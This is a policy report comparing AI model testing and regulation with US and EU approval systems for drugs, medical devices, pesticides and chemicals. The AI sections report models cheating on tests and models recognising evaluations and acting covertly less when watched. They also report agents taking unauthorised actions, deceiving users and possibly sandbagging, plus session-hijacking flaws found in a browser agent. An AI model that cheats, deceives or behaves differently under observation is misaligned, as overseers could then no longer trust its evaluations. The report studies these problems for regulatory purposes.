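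The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American equivalent of AISI, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. These agreements are voluntary, as is the framework created by the executive order of June 2026.

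The test results have mainly changed who can use Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because its capabilities had increased so much. In June, Anthropic began offering its strongest models in two versions, a public one called Fable and a restricted one called Mythos.

Outside tests can also lead developers to fix flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the agent's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day.

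In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. Such short deadlines favour automated tests, which can run overnight, over uplift trials, which take longer because they need volunteers.

Readers of a system card also depend heavily on the company that wrote it. Anthropic corrected its June card after finding that the card described a grading change that had not yet been applied to the runs behind one published score. The benchmark had little to do with safety, but outsiders could hardly have caught the mistake. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares the same card with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are and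 does not evaluate the models directly.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have turned some of this voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessment for each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar core requirements and requires incident reports within 72 hours, but it does not protect whistleblowers, as CSIS notes. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

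These laws cover only extreme harms, which the state bills generally define as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They do not cover the harm done by thousands of small-time fraudsters with a model's help.

The laws leave the most important decisions to the company. California does not specify which tests developers must run, how intensively or how long they must test the model, or which results would make it too dangerous to release. A developer could publish an alarming result and still lawfully release the model, as long as it had followed its own framework. American carmakers also certify their own cars, but the government writes the standards.

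Legislators have repeatedly tried to require third-party evaluations. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he commissioned a report on alternatives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) proposed third-party evaluations. California lawmakers added a requirement for them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York dropped a similar clause after fierce opposition. In both states, developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator (CSIS).

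Illinois kept the requirement, but its auditor only reviews whether developers comply with their own policies, according to Fortune (2026). Such an auditor can catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but not one that promised too little. This gives companies a reason to keep their policies vague.

*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three laws, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument has some merit, since a law that named particular tests in 2024 would by now require tests that nearly every model passes. But a law could leave the choice of tests to an agency, as car safety law does, and still give someone other than the developer the final decision. Congress may not go that far. The bipartisan draft released in June would build on the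 framework emerging in the states, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a tester runs a model 10,000 times and it never fails. If it fails with probability p on each use, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

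- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p ≈ 3 / n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. ChatGPT alone was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. The model's true failure rate could be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to 1,000 failures in a billion uses would take 3 million tests without a failure.

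Whether 300,000 failures matter depends on how serious they are. A developer can tolerate 300,000 clumsy answers, but even one answer that helps somebody start an epidemic is too many. The same reasoning applies to the incidents Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1. A rate just under 0.01 percent would still mean almost 100,000 incidents in a billion completions.

The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which safety tests almost never are. Testers choose hard cases on purpose, so the formula may overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. But 10,000 versions of one question are not 10,000 independent tests, and they provide little evidence about situations that nobody thought to include.

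### One right answer and sixteen

Developers usually report how often a model gets a question right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer correctly when asked repeatedly. Its 544 questions are simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in groups of four, made up of a question and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, put every question to each of 18 models six times and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

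The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. The table also shows the share of Gray Swan's test runs in which each model cheated.

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
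| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. As a result, it gave 16 correct answers in a row much more often than it would have if its errors were spread at random. In that case, a model that is right 97.8 percent of the time would do so only about 70 percent of the time. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model always failed and half to questions it failed only some of the time.

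A safety tester has to look for both intermittent errors and consistent failures. Repeating a question will expose the intermittent errors, but a consistent failure appears only when someone asks the question that triggers it. Among the top 12 models, between 61 and 85 percent of the groups with any failure had it on just one of the four questions, so a tester who asked only one of the other three would have missed it.

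A model's test results also depend on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before answering. If a company tests a model at its highest setting and sells it at a lower one, the results may not apply to the product it sells.

None of these questions is about safety. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores overstate how often models make simple mistakes in everyday use. But a model has to refuse to help build a weapon every time it is asked, and if it can't reliably count mugs, there is little reason to assume it will refuse consistently.

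The models ranked differently on cheating than on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent than Gemini 4 Hydrogen but cheated less than a quarter as often, so one test can't replace the other. The worst results came from Gemini 3.8 Flash and from Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9 percent of runs (InternetUA).

Small differences between the cheating rates are less reliable. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 percentage points. That could explain the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the results harder to game but prevents outsiders from examining the scenarios.

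### Models that recognise a test

Relying on any of these results means assuming that a model behaves in use as it did in the test. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would correctly tell which was the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human judges. Models have become much more capable since then and have very likely improved at this too.

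Recognising a test does little harm unless the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that models do. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained the model o3 to stop acting covertly against its instructions. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes nobody is testing it.

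Models still misbehave in tests often enough to make testing worthwhile. In a British evaluation reported in August 2026, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Bad conduct in a test is more informative than good conduct, because a model that recognises the test has little reason to behave worse than it normally would. In tests for dangerous capabilities, however, a model might hide what it can do, which is why Anthropic looks for sandbagging.

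Better disguised tests will help for a while, but the more durable remedy is to measure how models behave in ordinary use, as Europe did with diesel cars. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by a non-profit evaluator, records 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception. The list can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Developers could calculate a rate from their own logs, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1, though only for behaviour their monitors can detect.

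### Who should do the testing

A developer has the best access to its own model. It can test unfinished versions, remove the safeguards, look at the training data and keep testing for months. It also employs many of the people who know most about how such models fail. But it has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell the model. A company can publish bad news about itself, as Anthropic did when it reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest than its predecessors. But bad results don't always reach regulators. Boeing's test pilot wrote down a catastrophic result that the FAA never saw.

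Government testers have no product to sell, and they can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that no company should have. They can be very effective when they have good access. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, it received versions of the models with some protections removed and sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. But a tester that needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, and Anthropic's refusal in September showed that permission can lapse. A tester that answers to a minister is also still exposed to the government's political interests, even though it is independent of the company.

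Private evaluators vary the most. METR persuaded Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to give it access to models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the agents these companies use internally. Few governments have obtained comparable access. Gray Swan publishes unflattering results about every developer it tests, but as a security company it gains when customers worry about safety. An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

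The payment problem is the easier one to fix. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have the government both examine developers itself and accredit private verifiers. Developers could choose some of these verifiers, but the government would assign others to audit them. In the last phase of the plan, the government would assign one verifier for each area of risk. A verifier assigned by the government has much less reason to please the developer. In a separate paper, ARI argues that private testers should take over only gradually, and only if a healthy market develops, and that the government must keep the power to act when they fail.

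This divides the work better than any of the three state laws does. The developer would still run most of the tests, since nobody else can run as many, and the assigned verifier would repeat a sample of them and add some that the developer had not seen. The arrangement would work only if the law also gave verifiers the right to test the model before release, with enough time and with the safeguards switched off where necessary. Otherwise a developer could treat an assigned verifier the way Anthropic treated AISI.

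## Registration and approval of drugs, medical devices and chemicals

Drug makers also run most of the tests on their own products, but they cannot sell a drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed the results and approved it. Medical devices, pesticides and industrial chemicals have their own systems. Some are nearly as strict, while others require little more than a form. The systems also differ in how they treated products already in use when the rules took effect.

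### How a drug gets approved

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests. Before giving the drug to people, it sends the FDA the animal results, a plan for the trial and the agreement of an ethics board. It can start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The company therefore only has to notify the FDA before the trial, although it needs approval to sell the drug.

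Trials on people normally have three phases, with these typical sizes according to the FDA:

- Phase 1 (20 to 80 people) looks for a tolerable dose and immediate side effects.
- Phase 2 (a few dozen to about 300) looks for signs that the drug works in people who have the disease.
- Phase 3 (several hundred to about 3,000) measures the benefit, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

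The company then submits everything it has learned, including the animal data. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the review takes 6 to 10 months. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists each assess their part of the evidence. Inspectors visit the factory and some of the trial sites, where they check the trial data the company received against patients' medical records. They inspect 300 to 400 trial investigators a year and find serious violations by about 3 percent of them.

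A senior FDA official decides whether to approve the drug, sometimes after hearing from a panel of outside experts. If the drug isn't approved, the FDA sends a letter listing what is wrong with the application. Approval means only that the drug's benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

The FDA also approves the label, which states what the drug is for and how to use it. The company can promote the drug only for those uses, but doctors can prescribe it for others. To add a use or change the dose or the manufacturing process, the company must file a supplementary application.

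### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze. The mixture killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test it, and the FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had labeled the drug an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe. But a company could sell the drug without explicit approval if the FDA did not reject its application within sixty days, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 study of the debate over drug regulation.

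Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, led to the next change. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because the company had not tested it adequately. But companies could hand out experimental drugs with almost no supervision, and doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that a drug was experimental. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, 624 of them reportedly pregnant. Ten babies with deformities were born to women who had taken these American supplies early in pregnancy.

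The Kefauver–Harris amendments of 1962 gave the FDA control over human trials and required patients' consent. They also removed the time limit on the FDA's review, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value, and the disaster gave him the votes he needed. The Cato Institute (2024), a frequent critic of the FDA, cites drug researchers who believed that the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Even if they were right, the controls on experimental use were a sensible response to what had happened in the United States.

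Complying with the new rules took a lot of paperwork. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for one in 1958. Its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine was about 72,000 pages long.

### Approving a bad drug and delaying a good one

The FDA can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a useful one from patients. Stricter rules make the first mistake less common and the second more common.

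Suppose a drug would save B lives if it is good and cost H lives if it is harmful, and the chance that it is good is p. An official who counts every death equally should approve it when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. But suppose the official treats each death from a harmful drug as if it were w deaths, because those are the deaths that bring blame. The official will then approve only if:

- p > wH / (B + wH)

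If B and H are both 1,000 and w is 1, the official approves any drug that is more likely good than bad. If w is 9, the official waits until a drug is 90 percent likely to be good, and patients it would have helped die in the meantime.

Officials have good reason to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a useful one. A family harmed by an approved drug can identify it and appear before Congress, whereas someone who dies waiting for a drug may never have heard of it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency could not find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Seidman reports that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had the power to block new heart medicines. The FDA approved no new heart medicines between 1968 and 1972.

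Patients who know that a drug is awaiting approval can press regulators to move faster. AIDS patients protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency set up accelerated approval. This lets it approve a drug for a serious illness based on a substitute measure, such as the amount of HIV in the blood, while the company continues to study whether patients benefit. Congress also let the FDA charge companies fees in 1992 in return for meeting review deadlines.

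### Measuring the cost of the 1962 law

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

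- n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year. X and P measure prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, when companies were deciding what to develop. N is the number of drugs already introduced, and the other letters are constants. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if nothing else had changed, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law.

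A fall in the number of new drugs does no harm if the missing drugs would have been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, they would have stopped prescribing the drugs as they learned better. Demand for drugs introduced before 1962 hardly fell in their first four years, so he concluded that patients had wasted little on them. As Seidman summarises the results, the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million in reduced competition. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

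The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the agency's idea of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a fall. Senators also objected that a drug's popularity with doctors is weak evidence of its medical value.

That objection is strong, because the FDA later checked the older drugs. The 1962 law required evidence of effectiveness for drugs that had entered the market since 1938, and expert panels reviewed more than 3,000 of them. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of the ineffective drugs for years, so steady demand was poor evidence that a drug worked.

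Peltzman's estimate of the fall in new drugs is also uncertain, since it rests on 15 years of data and attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Britain is a useful comparison because it did not adopt the same rules. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation roughly halved the productivity of research, which is much less than the whole decline.

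### Lives lost to delay

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared individual drugs in Britain and the United States and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting them early than it had lost from side effects. Unlike Peltzman's work, Wardell's persuaded the FDA. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier claim that American patients were missing nothing.

One of Wardell's examples was practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, which he estimated could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and caused dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The FDA's caution spared Americans those injuries but also delayed their access to beta-blockers, the class of drugs that includes practolol, which later trials showed to reduce deaths after heart attacks.

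A more reliable estimate comes from the fees and deadlines introduced in 1992, which shortened reviews without changing the legal standard. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the new system caused all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. So speeding up reviews from the FDA's pace in the early 1990s was worthwhile, though this doesn't show that the agency should accept weaker evidence.

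Delays in approval are especially harmful in emergencies. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

### One trial or two

For decades the FDA usually wanted two convincing phase 3 trials. In February 2026 two of its leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus supporting evidence would become the default. They concede that a second trial strongly protects against chance results. A useless drug has about 250 chances in 10,000 of passing one trial, but only 6 in 10,000 of passing two. They argue that laboratory evidence now makes the second trial unnecessary in most cases, and that skipping it would save $30 million to $150 million.

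How much protection the second trial adds depends on how many of the drugs that reach this stage are any good. If a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, the figures are:

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

A regulator that requires two trials also rejects 19 percent of the drugs that work, compared with 10 percent if it requires one. A single trial is therefore reasonable where scientists understand the disease and most candidate drugs succeed, but risky where most fail.

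The FDA partly recognises this in its draft guidance of June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the usual statistical threshold may not be enough when a drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand. In July the FDA's acting head backed away from some other policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*.

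The change may matter less than it seems. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval had already been one since 2017.

### What appears after approval

Most of the main trials behind drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18 percent chance of including a case. If 2 million people then take the drug, about 400 will have liver failure.

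Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often such problems emerge by following the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, new safety problems had affected 71 of them, or 32 percent, according to the abstract in the PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. The first problem typically appeared about four years after approval. Most problems led to warnings, and only three of the 123 safety actions were withdrawals. The study therefore shows that the FDA still has much to learn about a drug after approving it, but much less often that it should have refused the drug.

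Drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of later safety problems, as did drugs approved close to a review deadline. The deadline finding suggests that officials sometimes hurry when time is short, though difficult applications may also take longer to review. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval had some later safety action. That count includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so it is not comparable with their figure.

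Companies must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction to their drugs within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients can also report reactions. The agency received 1.2 million reports in 2016, but it often can't tell how many people took a drug or whether the drug caused the problem. Reporting works best for conditions that are otherwise rare. A doctor who sees an unusual kind of liver failure may suspect a new pill, but few doctors would suspect the pill when a 65-year-old has a heart attack. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The decisive evidence came from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon.

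Since 2008 the FDA has been building Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and medical records for patterns. By 2015 it drew on records covering 178 million people. Some researchers were disappointed with its early results, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA can also require studies after approval, but these may take a long time, as the opioid studies did.

### Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce

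Requiring approval also changes what companies learn about their drugs. A trial is expensive, may show that the drug doesn't work, and helps competitors who sell the same drug. Without a legal requirement, a company may do better to spend the money on advertising, since neither doctors nor patients can easily check its claims. Seidman notes that drug companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States.

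This is the best reply to Peltzman, who counted the limits on advertising as a loss of information. If the advertised claims were unreliable, doctors lost little and gained trial results they could trust. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has made this argument at length about drugs and, with Carson Ezell, considered whether it applies to AI.

Colchicine, an old gout remedy, shows that this evidence can be valuable but expensive. It was on sale long before 1938, and American companies sold it without FDA approval. In the 2000s the FDA began pressing makers of such drugs to apply for approval. One company ran a trial with fewer than 200 patients and found that less than half the traditional dose worked as well and caused far less diarrhoea. The FDA approved the company's version in 2009 and gave it temporary exclusive rights. The price rose from about 9 cents a pill to $4.85. A publicly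 funded trial could have produced the same knowledge much more cheaply, but nobody had paid for one in those decades.

### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

Congress extended the FDA's powers over medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women. The riskiest new devices need approval based on their own evidence, much like drugs. Most devices that need a review get *clearance* instead, through a route called 510(k) after the section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average clearance and 1,200 on a full approval.

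The predicate may itself have reached the market through clearance, and so may its own predicate, but nobody compares the latest device with the first. Suppose 5 percent of the first devices fail, and each new device fails 3 percent more often than the one before it. A trial would need more than 300,000 patients in each group to reliably detect the difference between the first two generations. But after 10 generations the failure rate is 34 percent higher than at the start, and after 24 it has doubled.

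DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, brought a metal hip to the American market this way, without a clinical trial. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the hip's ancestry through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some were metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy recalled its hip in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

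The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended in 2011 that Congress replace the 510(k) route, because resemblance to an older device doesn't show that either one is safe. Manufacturers reply that devices improve through small changes, and they are right that a new trial for every syringe would be a waste. This argument is weaker for an implant that stays in the body for 20 years, because its worst faults may appear only with time. For simple devices, a fixed standard that each new model must meet is a better way to handle accumulating changes, and since 2019 the FDA has allowed this for some well-understood types.

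Devices sold before 1976 could stay on the market. The FDA was supposed to require full approval later for the riskiest old types and for newer devices based on them, but it took decades. It did not require approval for metal-on-metal hip implants until 2016, six years after the DePuy recall.

### Pesticides and the duty to return

American law requires pesticides to be registered, which means approved, by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The maker submits studies of how the product affects people, wildlife and water, and the EPA decides whether it would cause "unreasonable adverse effects", taking into account benefits such as larger harvests. The EPA can limit the crops, doses and methods of use, and can cancel a registration if new evidence shows that the risks outweigh the benefits.

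Unlike a drug's approval, a pesticide's registration comes up for review at least every 15 years, because tests improve and damage to bees or groundwater may take years to appear. But reviews need staff, and Congress has extended the deadline for finishing the first round from October 2022 to October 2026.

In 1988 Congress also ordered the EPA to reassess every pesticide registered before November 1984, using up-to-date studies supplied by the makers. By 2008 the EPA had finished with 613 groups of related ingredients. It found 384 eligible to stay on the market, in many cases with new restrictions. The other 229 were withdrawn, mostly because no company would support them. Some of those were probably dangerous, and others earned too little to pay for the studies.

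### Industrial chemicals in America and Europe

The United States took nearly the opposite approach to industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing substances stay on sale without new tests. To restrict one, the EPA had to prove that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. To order a company to run tests, the agency first needed evidence of possible risk or wide exposure, which was hard to get without tests.

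The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991. In four decades the agency restricted only five existing substances or groups of substances under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Companies had to give the EPA 90 days' notice before making a new chemical, and could then go ahead unless the agency acted. The law therefore favoured old chemicals over new ones that might have been safer.

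In 2016, Congress reversed the default for new chemicals, so the EPA must now decide whether a new substance is likely to present an unreasonable risk before a company can make it. The agency must also evaluate existing chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time. At that minimum rate, evaluating a tenth of the original 62,000 would take centuries if each evaluation took three years. In 2024, the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in use.

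The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, makes companies responsible for providing safety data on their chemicals, under the rule of "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit information about its hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. Existing substances also had to be registered, with deadlines of 2010 for the largest quantities, 2013 for medium ones and 2018 for the rest.

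The European Chemicals Agency checks that each REACH registration file is complete, but registration is not approval, and the agency examines only some files closely. In 2018 it asked for more information after about three-quarters of its detailed checks, though it had chosen many of those files because it suspected gaps. For the most dangerous substances, the EU can set a date after which companies need specific permission to use them.

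| System | New products | Products already in use |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 law | Sale allowed unless the FDA objected in time | Older drugs stayed on sale |
| US drugs, 1962 law | Approval of safety and effectiveness | Experts reviewed drugs introduced since 1938, and about a third of those judged by 1984 failed |
| US devices, 1976 law | Approval, clearance or general controls, depending on risk | Stayed on sale, with approval of the riskiest types postponed for decades |
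| US pesticides | Approval, with review every 15 years | Makers had to supply new studies, and 229 of 613 groups left the market |
| US chemicals, 1976 law | Notice to the EPA, with a decision required since 2016 | About 62,000 stayed on sale without new tests |
| EU chemicals, REACH | Registration with data | Makers had to submit data in stages by 2018 |

Products already on sale are harder to regulate than new ones, because people depend on them and companies will defend the income. Pesticide reassessment and the EU's REACH regulation handled this best. Both let most products stay on sale while companies gathered the evidence at their own expense. REACH also set deadlines after which a company without data could no longer sell the substance. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, gave companies that knew little about their products a strong incentive not to find out more.

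## Registration and approval of AI models

No country reviews AI models the way the FDA reviews drugs, though China comes close for chatbots offered to the public. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to notify it, and sellers of AI for sensitive uses to certify their products. The United States has no federal law requiring either, but members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let officials block a model.

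### What a register can do

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of large AI models. Hadfield also wants governments to register AI agents. Under proposals of this kind, a developer would tell the government who built a model, how large it is, how much compute and what kinds of data went into it, and how it performed in safety tests. Much of this would have to stay confidential, because competitors and thieves could use it.

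A register mainly helps officials reach the right developers quickly. Suppose researchers discover a prompt that defeats the safeguards of every model trained in a certain way. An official with a register could look up the affected models and phone their developers the same day. Without one, the official would depend on news reports and miss any unannounced models. A register would also show legislators how many models a proposed threshold would cover. But it can't make a model safer, and if nobody checks the entries, some will be false.

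The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the three bills in Congress, includes a simpler register that lists companies instead of models. A large developer would have to file its name, addresses, contacts and owners every year, and pay a fee, before it could develop or run a frontier model. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. A listed company would have to name only a majority owner, which many listed companies do not have. The bill requires registration but not approval, because it gives the Commerce Department no power to refuse a filing.

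The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day. A company counts as "large" if it spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or more than $900,000 a day. For a company at that threshold, the penalty would add about 1 percent to its AI costs.

### China's filing system

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began with something close to registration. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to file a description and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. The rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, added a security assessment for services that can sway public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

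A technical standard sets the pass marks for that assessment:

- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of 300, the model must refuse at least 95 percent.
- It writes at least 500 questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer. In a sample of 300, the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

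The last test penalises a company for blocking legitimate questions, a good idea that American proposals mostly lack. The refusal test is far too lenient for the worst dangers, though, because a model could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions for making a virus. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might say, such as political subversion, discrimination or false information, and few concern what an agent might do.

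The Chinese procedure works as approval, although its legal name is a filing. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only at the end of August, when the first group of companies got clearance. Officials can put questions to a model themselves and send it back for changes, and the company has to wait if they don't respond.

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the process, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. China has shown that a regulator can clear four or five services a week while the industry grows quickly. Its experience is weak evidence that approval makes AI safer, because the main purpose is to control speech and the regulator doesn't publish the test results. An app built on a model that is already on the list needs only a simpler local registration, and the rules exempt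 models that a company uses only for research or inside its own business.

### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model and a product built on it differently. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can disagree. The developer doesn't have to wait for permission to release the model, but it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

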